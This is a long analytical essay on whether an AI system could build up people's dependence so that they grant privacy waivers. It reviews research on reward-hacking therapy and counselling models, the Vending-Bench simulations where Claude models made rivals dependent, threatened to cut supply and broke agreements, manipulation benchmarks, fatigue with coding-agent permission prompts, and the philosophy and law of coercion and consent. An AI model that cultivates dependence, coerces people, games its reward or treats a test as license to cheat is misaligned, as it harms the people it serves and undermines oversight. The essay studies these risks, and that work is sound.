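Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). When only 2 percent of therapy users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful habits. A test whose simulated users are all independent would not trigger behaviour that the model shows only with dependent users.

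Reading the model's reasoning was of limited help. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model reason in a private scratchpad, and compared what it wrote about the same user when given dependent traits and when given independent ones. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, with training distorting the model's justifications to fit whatever earned reward, but they warn that the written reasoning may not be what produced the reply. A care assistant scored on total wellbeing would have an even easier justification, because sharing a resident's records may actually help many people.

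The same training had similar effects on the Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. But all the users were simulated, and nobody has repeated the experiment on real people, partly because it could harm them.

### Training over several replies

Training over several turns has since become more stable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model in conversations where it gave up to four replies and another language model played the patient. The score came from a reward model, a system that predicts which reply clinical psychologists would prefer. Performance on a separate test of mental health support improved at first and then declined, but the score kept rising because the counsellor was exploiting flaws in the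 reward model.

Most of the exploits were stylistic, such as stacking several questions into one reply or ending with a choice between two options. In a version trained on single replies, about 60 percent of replies eventually began with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues did not measure whether patients grew dependent, and their reward did little to encourage dependence, which could raise the score only if it led to replies that psychologists would like. If a company scored the same counsellor on patients' own ratings, or on how often they came back, dependence could raise the score directly.

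When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 examples that penalised the known exploits, the next counsellor found mostly different exploits. They had more success with a second language model that looked for new exploits during training and added penalties for them. This helps only with exploits that such a model can recognise in the text, and a patient's gradually increasing reliance may not appear in any single conversation.

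Training can also affect vulnerable users unintentionally. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. This is not cultivation, because the training rewarded warmth and not dependence, but it suggests that a friendlier care assistant could become least candid with the residents who most need candor.

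### A competitor made dependent

In early 2026 a language model made another AI dependent on it and exploited that dependence. This happened in a simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. Its score is the money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes thousands of turns, according to Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the company's founders, so relationships have far longer to develop than in a one-reply therapy session. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

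Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published in April, describes how an earlier version of the model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did nothing similar.

These are the steps of the plan in the care town, carried out through the leverage channel. The model supplied something useful until the other party needed it, then demanded control over a decision that belonged to that party. The printing-press owner faced the same kind of threat. But no rule in the simulation protected a competitor's prices, so the model was under no rights constraint and didn't need a waiver.

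The model came up with the tactic of making others dependent without being told to. The prompt set its goal, which was to maximise its profits relative to its competitors', so a competitor's loss was as good as a gain. The prompt also included a warning that after a year only the most profitable agents could continue and the others would face shutdown. A care assistant scored on total wellbeing would have to count a resident's losses against the benefits of her waiver. That gives it less reason to pressure her, but her losses wouldn't be enough to deter it when the waiver helps hundreds of families.

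Anthropic does not state how often the behaviour occurred or whether the competitor gave in. Andon Labs did not have access to the final model, which Anthropic expected to behave at least modestly better because it was somewhat more prosocial in other internal tests.

The order of events does not show that the model made its rivals dependent on purpose. Wholesale trade is profitable in itself, so the model may have started selling for profit and noticed its leverage later. One could test this by running the simulation with a rule that prevents suppliers from attaching conditions or cutting anyone off. If the model then stopped trying to supply its rivals, it had probably been supplying them to make them dependent.

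A plan written down in advance is better evidence. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) quotes a plan by Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's pricing. The model's reasoning mentioned making a profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", so dependence was part of the purpose from the start, alongside profit. This comes closer to cultivation than any other language-model result described here, but it is one instance, and, as with the therapy model, the reasoning a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour.

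### Later runs and what they add

Andon Labs has tested a series of Anthropic's models, and only some of them used supply as a source of power.

| Model | When reported | What it did to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Sold snacks at a considerable markup to competitors who were already desperate |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | Made a competitor dependent, then threatened to cut off supply |
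| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No deceptive or power-seeking conduct found, though it still joined price cartels |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Planned to make a competitor dependent |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Offered bulk discounts to competitors who followed its retail prices |

Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 exploited a need it had apparently not created. That resembles waiting for a resident's crisis more than making her dependent. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being told to. Its conditional discount is closer to paying for a waiver than to threatening someone who cannot refuse. The offer would give Opus 5 leverage over a competitor once that competitor had dropped its other suppliers.

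It is hard to say whether these tactics paid. Fable 5 finished behind both of its opponents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, in the Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won its contest with an average balance of $11,182, but TechFeed reports that it also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Nobody has separated what Opus 5 earned from wholesaling from what it earned by breaking agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money, which fits the idea that ruthless tactics pay, though the models may have differed in many other ways.

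Fable 5's Arena results come from only five runs, and Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into a single evaluation. The models also sometimes identified the setting as a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were not real. A model that treats the exercise as a game might behave better towards residents it believed to be real. According to TechFeed, however, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, objects that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

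The episodes weaken one reason for thinking an AI would never find the plan. A recommender has to find each step by chance and be rewarded for it. A language model has been trained on text about monopolies, loyalty schemes and hostile suppliers, and can combine these ideas into a plan it has never tried. None of the recorded behaviour required a reward for dependence within the simulation. The model needed a goal, a task long enough for the plan to work, and some way to keep track of its relationships. A care assistant with a year of records and a target for total wellbeing would have all three.

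### Models told to increase dependence

An instruction can easily produce this behaviour in a language model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as advisers in 1,000 scenarios, on matters such as emotional support, shopping and career choices. Another language model, GPT-4o, played the user for four turns. A judge model then scored the adviser from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, including fostering dependence, and rated how far the user kept an independent judgement.

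Across the models, the average score for fostering dependence was between 2 and 3. The models did this especially often in conversations about emotional support. Each scenario includes a hidden instruction that gives the adviser its main objective, so these averages don't measure spontaneous behaviour. The judge also saw the adviser's private reasoning, so an adviser could score high without the user seeing anything manipulative.

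Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two models. In one set, they told the adviser to steer the user towards a particular option, keep the conversation going or increase the user's dependence. In the other, they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the first set raised the dependence score by 0.70 and the emotional blackmail score by 0.36, while the second lowered them by 1.41 and 1.03. For GPT-5.4, neither set made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

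So a model's response to pressure depends on how its developers built it. Of the five most capable models for which Yue and colleagues had general rankings, four had the highest overall manipulation scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower. Greater ability seems to make manipulation easier without making it inevitable. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 also suggest that a plain instruction to respect autonomy can substantially reduce manipulation, at least over four turns and when the model isn't rewarded for ignoring the instruction.

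Advisers tended to score higher for fostering dependence where users resisted less, with a correlation of −0.73. This compares averages for each model and type of scenario, so it does not show that fostering dependence made any particular user give in. The timing also differed from the plan in the care town. Advisers appealed to dependence mostly in the later turns, after they had framed the problem, whereas cultivation would foster dependence before making the request.

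In one prompted experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice over five to ten exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden aim in some of the conversations, and one of the harmful aims was to increase dependence and engagement. A model with this aim might, for example, tell someone who said they were lonely that it could be the one place they turned to. Human annotators checked a sample of the conversations and confirmed that the model had pursued its assigned aims. The experiment measured changes in belief, such as whether participants thought AI could provide emotional support, but did not follow them long enough to see whether they came to depend on it.

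The town or its supplier would have to decide to give an instruction of this kind, and someone could find it by reading the prompt. The waiver problem concerns an assistant with no such instruction. It might be told only to improve wellbeing and respect everyone's rights, and then reading the prompt would not reveal the behavior.

### Evidence that models support users' independence

Some models have become better at leaving decisions to their users. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has another AI test it in many simulated situations, and a judge model scores the results, including whether the model supports users' independent action and decision-making. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, tested in about 2,300 sessions, scored significantly higher on this measure than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations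 of one model released in June, reports a small decline from Mythos Preview, based on about 2,900 sessions.

The improvement is evidence that commercial training doesn't inevitably push models towards making people dependent. Developers can evidently train for independence and measure some progress. But Anthropic explains that the judge scores every session on every quality, whatever its topic, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing models. They don't measure how often a model fosters dependence when it could.

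These audits and the vending simulation can give very different impressions of the same family of models. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs published the contest in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Both findings could be accurate. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its tests seldom combined long runs with several competing agents, the conditions in which the dependent wholesale customer appeared.

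The tests also differ in who the model deals with. An audit of user autonomy measures how it treats its user, while the vending simulation sets it against rivals. A model could consistently support its users' independence and still exploit a competitor. The residents of the care town are the assistant's users, but each resident who refuses a waiver also keeps it from a higher score. To find out whether a model would treat them as users or as competitors, one would have to give it a long task in which the people it serves can also refuse something it needs.

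## Do people who rely more on a system concede more to it?

The two-period model assumed that dependence raises the chance of a waiver from 10 to 70 percent. To measure the real effect, researchers could make a random half of a group dependent on a service and then ask everyone for the same waiver, but nobody appears to have run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from records of what people let an AI agent do as they get used to it, and from cases in which a company changed the terms of a service its users could hardly leave.

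### Permissions for a coding agent

Claude Code is an Anthropic product that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Approving one command resembles a waiver for a single act, while turning on automatic approval resembles one for a class of acts.

Experienced users more often let AI agents run without any manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press article on Anthropic's data, reports that new users do this in about 20 percent of sessions and people with roughly 750 previous sessions do it in over 40 percent.

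Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but notes that part of it may come from people who wanted an independent agent from the start. Manual approval is the default, and they may change the settings only after getting to know the product.

The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who disliked how the agent behaved could have quit before reaching that number.

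Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users have therefore conceded less than you would conclude from the approval figures alone. A resident of the care town could not supervise her assistant this way, because stopping it after it had sent her file to a hospital would not bring the file back.

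Some of the extra permission may be justified. Anthropic concludes that users give its models less latitude than the models can handle. If so, experienced users are correcting excessive caution, and residents who had good evidence that sharing their records was safe would probably do the same.

How much people concede also depends on what a product lets them concede. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and no way to set permissions for the remote browser that its agent mode operates. Even if users of either mode came to trust it more, their rate of automatic approval could not have risen.

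### Trust or fatigue?

Claude Code users approve nearly every individual request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which even a careful user would approve. The increase could also come from safer requests or a different mix of users.

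To find out whether people still read permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Early in a session they blocked about 17 percent of such commands, but after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5 percent.

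This is the best evidence that people scrutinize requests less as requests accumulate, though it probably exaggerates how careless they are. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who always click quickly.

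Fatigue belongs to the trust channel because tired people scrutinize requests less, even if they don't trust the system more than before. But it can set in within a single session and doesn't require dependence. A care assistant could tire residents by asking them to confirm every appointment and delivery, then send the waiver in the same format.

People can be compliant about one kind of request and demanding about another. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Users may often reject a plan to ask for changes, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a resident would look harder at a separate letter about her medical records than at a fortieth confirmation box.

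Many users stop permission requests from appearing. By June 2026, half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule stays in force even if the user wrote it in a moment of irritation. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by requests granted more than they should have.

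Software can then extend these concessions. One system that Michael and Roesner surveyed uses a limited set of a user's past decisions to predict what the user would permit. If the care assistant did this, it could treat hasty clicks on appointments as permission to share a file. Anthropic's automated reviewer has made a related mistake. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the reviewer let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action.

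Leverage probably explains little of the approval rate for single commands, because a programmer loses little by refusing one. A programmer loses more by insisting on approving everything manually. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted the automated reviewer, people who use it submit about 25 percent more finished pieces of code. The most productive programmers may have been the first to switch, so the true difference could be smaller. But a programmer whose employer has come to expect the faster pace can't easily go back to checking each step.

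On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Most users will no longer be asked for permission, so later records will show less about what they are willing to allow.

### WhatsApp's new terms

A coding agent's users can usually switch to a competitor. WhatsApp's users had a harder choice in January 2021, when the messaging app announced a new privacy policy detailing what it shared with its parent company, Facebook. eMarketer's *WhatsApp* reports that people downloaded a rival app, Signal, about 7.5 million times between 6 and 10 January, over 40 times as often as in the week before, and Telegram 5.6 million times.

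Few of them gave up WhatsApp. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* summarises a study by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose, in which about 26 percent of users wanted to switch because of the update. Only a quarter of those succeeded, and 0.5 percent of users uninstalled the app. The main obstacles were that people's contacts were still on WhatsApp, other apps had different functions, and people felt they were losing control over which contacts they had on which app.

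This fits the leverage channel. Many people who objected kept using WhatsApp because leaving would have cut them off from others. According to Verdict's *WhatsApp forces users to accept changes through persistent reminders*, WhatsApp then planned to make refusing harder by gradually removing functions, including chat lists and incoming calls, for people who still hadn't accepted. It dropped that plan in late May 2021.

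Some users may have stayed without giving in. Roughly three quarters of users had no wish to switch, and many of them may not have minded the new terms. Others may have accepted the terms to stop the reminders, which would be fatigue again. The figures also measure only who left, so they can't be used to count who agreed.

Even the share who wanted to leave may depend on how easy leaving looks. In Brazil, eMarketer estimates that 99.8 percent of people who use messaging apps on their phones use WhatsApp. A quarter of internet users in one survey there called the changes invasive or disrespectful of their privacy, but only 13.7 percent planned to stop using the app. Some of the rest may have ruled out leaving because everyone they knew was on WhatsApp, or may have disliked the changes only mildly.

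To isolate the effect of dependence, we would need to compare people who depend on a system with similar people who faced the same terms but could easily leave. Srinivasan's account of Facebook's attempts to track its users before and after its rivals left the market provides a rough comparison. But the attempts were several years apart, and attitudes to privacy may have changed by the later ones.

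In 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered European users of Facebook and Instagram a different choice, between paying for a subscription without advertising and using the services free with tracking. A high rate of consent would be even harder to interpret here, because people who consent may be unable to do without Instagram or may just prefer tracking to a monthly fee. Someone who had joined the day before would also face the same choice.

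WhatsApp was hard to leave mainly because other people used it. A care assistant would have less of that advantage, because a resident can book visits through someone else even if her friends don't. The assistant would gain some of that advantage once the neighbours' rota and the nurse's line were gone.

### How much do people lose by going without?

The leverage channel depends on people losing more by refusing a system as they rely on it more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested what happens when daily AI users have to stop. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

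Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Time spent working, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. In about 8 percent of written responses, people described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example asking family members for recipes.

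People who had held an account for longer improved more on loneliness, although the leverage channel would lead us to expect them to find the break harder. How much time people normally spent with AI each day made no difference.

These results count against the idea that ordinary use of an assistant quickly makes it indispensable. They also suggest that using AI had replaced some contact with other people, which is how dependence could begin. These participants regained at least some of that contact within two weeks because the other people were still there, but a resident whose neighbours had turned to their own assistants might have nobody to ask.

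The experiment also excluded the people over whom an assistant would have the most leverage. Users could take part only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which ruled out anyone who would have needed $200. By participants' own estimates, two weeks without AI would cost them at most $80, so a threat to suspend the service for that long should not persuade any of them to accept a larger loss. A threat to withdraw it permanently could persuade them to accept more, up to about $2,080 a year if the weekly loss stays the same.

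There are other reasons for caution. Participants knew when the break would end, and those in the longer-break group could earn $80 for completing it, compared with $5.71 in the control group. About 14 percent of the longer-break group did not finish the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the control group. Of those in the longer-break group who finished it, 81 percent had fully complied. Most participants used ChatGPT for productivity, and help with writing emails is much easier to do without than medicine deliveries.

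Whether a person signs a waiver depends on the loss she *expects*. In the earlier example, a dependent resident signed because she expected to lose 8 by refusing and 7 by signing. If she learned from two weeks without the assistant that she would lose only 6 by refusing, she would refuse. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants to predict how the break would go, so we can't tell from their results whether people overestimate the loss.

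### People who are attached to a chatbot

Losing an AI may be harder when it serves as a companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found further reports of distress after companies altered or withdrew companions. The review describes these links as associations, and people who were already vulnerable may be more likely both to use a companion and to suffer when it changes.

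It is less clear whether such bonds are attachment in the psychological sense. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which covered 12 studies. A person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough with them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. The studies did not show that people's bonds with robots and chatbots meet this standard, or that they form a distinct behavioural addiction, which would involve losing control of the habit or continuing it despite real harm.

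The review is evidence that researchers have used words such as "addiction" too freely, but it does not show that nobody is attached. The reviewers had lost their original search records and describe their set of studies as incomplete. Yan (2026) reached a similar view of a wider literature in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*. Only 22 of the 51 publications on reliance and dependence reported original data, and Yan rated 16 of those as weaker evidence and six as moderate.

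An AI can have leverage over someone who feels nothing for it. The owner of the printing press was not attached to the publisher, and few WhatsApp users would have grieved its loss. Attachment matters mainly because it could give a chatbot leverage over people who have good alternatives for every practical task. Even if such users are rare, a system could learn to treat them differently, as Williams and colleagues' therapy model did when only 2 percent of its users were gameable.

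### Which of the model's numbers can be estimated?

Three of these findings can be turned into rough counterparts of p₀ and p₁, the chances of a waiver before and after building dependence. If building dependence does not itself reduce the AI's reward, doing so before asking gives a higher expected return than asking right away whenever the discount factor g is above p₀/p₁.

| Evidence | Channel | Before | After | Pays when g is above |
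|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers approving a dangerous command, early and after 50 requests | Trust, through fatigue | 83% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Claude Code sessions run without manual approval, new and experienced users | Mostly trust | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| WhatsApp users staying, without and with those who failed to switch | Leverage | 74% | 94% | 0.79 |
| Two-period model | All three | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

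The WhatsApp row rests on the strong assumptions that everyone who stayed accepted the terms and that everyone who failed to switch would have left if leaving had been easy. Even so, the rise is about 20 percentage points, compared with 60 in the two-period model. With the model's original cost of 20 and a waiver worth 100, an AI would not gain from building dependence in any of the three cases, even if it did not discount the future at all. If the waiver were worth 1,000, the thresholds would be 0.89, 0.55 and 0.81, so a patient AI could gain.

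These small rises may understate how much dependence can sway people who object. Most of the testers and WhatsApp users would have gone along from the start, which left little room for an increase. Among the WhatsApp users who wanted to leave, about three quarters stayed. The closest figure in the model is the 67 percent of initial refusers who would sign once dependent. But wanting to switch apps is a milder objection than refusing to share medical records, and staying with an app is not the same as signing a waiver.

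The preference channel has no row in the table because none of these studies measured whether people came to care less about a right they held. Experienced programmers may approve more commands because they care less about control, or they may care as much as ever but think the risk is low. To tell these apart, researchers could ask people at the start and again a year later how much they would pay to keep the same information private, assuming the same chance of misuse both times.

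A company could estimate both probabilities without deliberately making anyone dependent. It could ask a random half of its new users for a permission in their first week and ask the other half, in the same words, after six months. It would have to count people who left before the later request as not having agreed. Otherwise, the later group would include only people who liked the service enough to stay, and the effect of relying on it would look larger than it was.

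## Would counting only freely given waivers solve the problem?

A town could refuse to count any waiver that a resident gave because she depended on the assistant. Her file would stay protected, so the assistant would gain nothing by making her dependent. Courts can similarly refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress.

The care town would need a test for whether a waiver was freely given. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several, mostly with people in mind. The town's test would also have to work against an optimizer that scores higher whenever a waiver passes.

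### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from Nozick's paper "Coercion" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises. On his account, one person coerces another when the first credibly announces that a choice will have a bad consequence and the second avoids that choice partly for that reason. Coercion usually involves a threat, which would leave someone worse off than some baseline, rather than an offer, which would not. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline.

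In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of Nozick's cases (*Notes to Coercion*), a drug dealer will stop selling to an addict he usually supplies unless the addict assaults someone. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) explains why such a proposal is hard to classify as a threat or an offer. The addict normally gets his dose for $20, so the dealer is threatening to make him worse off than usual. But the dealer morally shouldn't supply drugs at all, and if that is the baseline, he is making an offer. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The addict prefers his usual supply, so the proposal is a threat.

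Suppose the care assistant will keep running a resident's errands only if she signs a waiver. This is a threat compared with last month, when it ran them unconditionally. It is also a threat compared with a world in which the assistant never came, because the district nurse would still answer the phone there. But it is a generous offer compared with managing alone in the town as it is today.

The assistant's part in setting the baseline adds a difficulty. It could have supplied its help in one-month blocks that lapse unless renewed. Residents would then expect the help to end each month, so renewal in return for a waiver would leave them better off than they expected. If the assistant also has no duty to go on helping, its proposal counts as an offer on both the normal and the moral baseline, and Nozick's rule for choosing between them does not apply.

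### Should the test depend on what the AI owes?

A moralised test of coercion measures a proposal against what the recipient is entitled to. In the best-known version, by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, the proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

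The assistant could easily pass the first part. Under a system of negative rights, it may not share her file without a waiver, but it has no duty to run her errands. Stopping them would violate none of her rights, so by this test her waiver is uncoerced. Zimmerman quotes Nozick's similar view that a worker who must work or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. The same gap in the rights constraint therefore permits the plan and makes the resulting waiver valid, unless the designers give residents a right to continued service.

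Zimmerman wants a test of coercion that does not depend on prior rights. In his example, A kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island where A owns a factory, and then offers him a terrible job. In a second version, B, who owns the island's only other factory, finds the man first and makes the same offer. Both exploit him, but only A coerces him, because only A actively keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

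An assistant that persuaded the council to close the nurse's line would resemble A, and one that arrived after the line had closed would resemble B. The care assistant falls between them. The line closed because residents preferred the assistant's service. Zimmerman's condition requires that the proposer put up obstacles, and good service is not obviously one. It might look like one if the assistant had provided the service because dependence would bring waivers. But that depends on how training selected the assistant's behaviour, which nobody could establish by examining the waiver.

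On other accounts, it doesn't matter how the dependence arose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan McGregor holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence and of its own power to influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious harm. That would cover an assistant that bargains over medicine deliveries, no matter who closed the nurse's line. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that sends the form politely and never mentions the deliveries.

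Joel Feinberg judges coercion by the pressure a person feels. In *Coercion*, Kiener describes Feinberg's example of a lecherous millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg considers this coercive even though the millionaire did not cause her situation. But a very attractive offer can exert as much pressure as a threat, so a large, honest payment for a waiver might also count as coercive. Kiener adds that defenders of unmoralised accounts often admit they need a further value judgement to explain when pressure invalidates consent.

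All these tests check for pressure, so they suit the leverage channel. A resident who signs without reading because the assistant has never let her down is under no pressure, and neither is one who has stopped caring about medical privacy. A rule against deception would help with the trust channel only if the assistant had deceived the resident.

### Exploitation and domination

A waiver can look wrong even when nobody coerced the person who gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which can benefit both sides. The dependent resident in the earlier example expected to lose 8 by refusing and 7 by signing, so signing leaves her 1 better off than refusing, while the rest of the town gains 100.

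The split of the gains is a poor test for exploitation, even though its lopsidedness seems to be what is wrong here. Suppose a hiker dying of thirst values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She receives 99.9 percent of the gains from the trade, yet most people would say that the seller exploited her. The encyclopedia suggests comparing what she got with what a fair deal would have given her. For the resident, the fair deal might be the waiver she would have negotiated while the nurse's line was open, perhaps a narrower one with an end date.

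The care assistant is also unusual because exploiters normally benefit from the person they exploit, whereas an assistant scored on total wellbeing keeps nothing for itself. Her neighbours benefit, and most of them don't know how the assistant obtained her signature. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that people object to exploitation because it uses someone's vulnerability, which degrades that person. This objection applies no matter who benefits.

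Republican political philosophers would object even before the assistant asked for anything. In their tradition, freedom means not living at another's mercy. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes Philip Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A resident whose assistant could stop her medicine deliveries at will is in a similar position, even if it never does.

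This view explains why a polite request can be a problem. The resident may sign because she knows what the assistant could do, even if no one has mentioned it. But the view doesn't supply a test for waivers. If the assistant's power to withdraw its help were enough to void her signature, no dependent resident could waive anything, however well the assistant behaved. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that the idea of a mere capacity to interfere can be too broad to capture domination as people experience it.

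It is also unclear who dominates her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, republicans usually reserve the term for agents who can act intentionally on beliefs and desires. If the assistant does not qualify, the council or company that controls it still could. In either case, the republican remedy is to put the power to withdraw services under someone else's control, which would protect her whether or not she signs a waiver.

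### The case for counting her waiver

A dependent person can understand what she is agreeing to. Ferguson (2024), writing mainly about sweatshop workers in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that people's consent to unfair terms is valid if they understand the contract, have time to think, and agree without anyone making an impermissible threat. He argues that such consent also removes the wrong of the unfairness.

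One of his arguments compares unfair deals with gifts. He once considered selling an old smartwatch, worth about $75, to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If he may charge the full price or nothing, it is hard to see why he could not validly agree to a price in between. Similarly, if a resident may donate her records to medical research, she should be able to release them in return for modest help with her errands.

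Ferguson also rejects the idea that poor alternatives prevent people from reasoning well. People in the most precarious position may be the most alert to which option is best for them. A resident who has lost the nurse's line may have thought harder about the waiver than anyone else in town.

But his conditions exclude some of the most important cases. If someone has a duty to rescue a drowning woman, a threat to leave her unless she pays is coercive, and her agreement is invalid. A resident who needs medicine tonight is in much the same position if the assistant has a duty to deliver it. Ferguson's argument is more persuasive for errands the resident could do without.

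Overriding a competent adult's decision also insults them. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that consent does more than give people control over what happens to them. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her will. She has all the control she needs, but something is still badly wrong if he stops only because of the barrier. It matters that he recognises her right to decide and lets it guide him.

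Healey is writing mainly about close relationships, but his point plausibly applies to the care town. Suppose the council tells an 80-year-old that her signature doesn't count because she relies on the assistant too much. She may be safer, but the council has stopped treating the decision as hers. Many of the people told this would be old or disabled, and others already decide things for them.

The same argument counts against cultivation. An assistant that spends a year making her less likely to refuse never shares a file without her consent, but it treats that consent as something to produce. Mary's husband would hardly be a better partner if he respected her every refusal while working to make her unable to refuse.

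Ferguson allows that consent may come in degrees and prefers a threshold above which it counts. A threshold would let the council accept waivers from mildly dependent people and reject them from those who could not realistically refuse. But the assistant could then learn to make people as dependent as the threshold allows.

### How European law draws the line

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, add that people must be able to consent to each purpose separately and to withdraw at any time. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and an organisation should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, especially if the organisation is a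 public authority. A council that ran the care assistant itself would therefore struggle to rely on residents' waivers.

In July 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied these rules to Facebook in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. It held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but the company must prove that they consented freely, and its dominance is an important factor in judging whether they did. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need and still use the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing.

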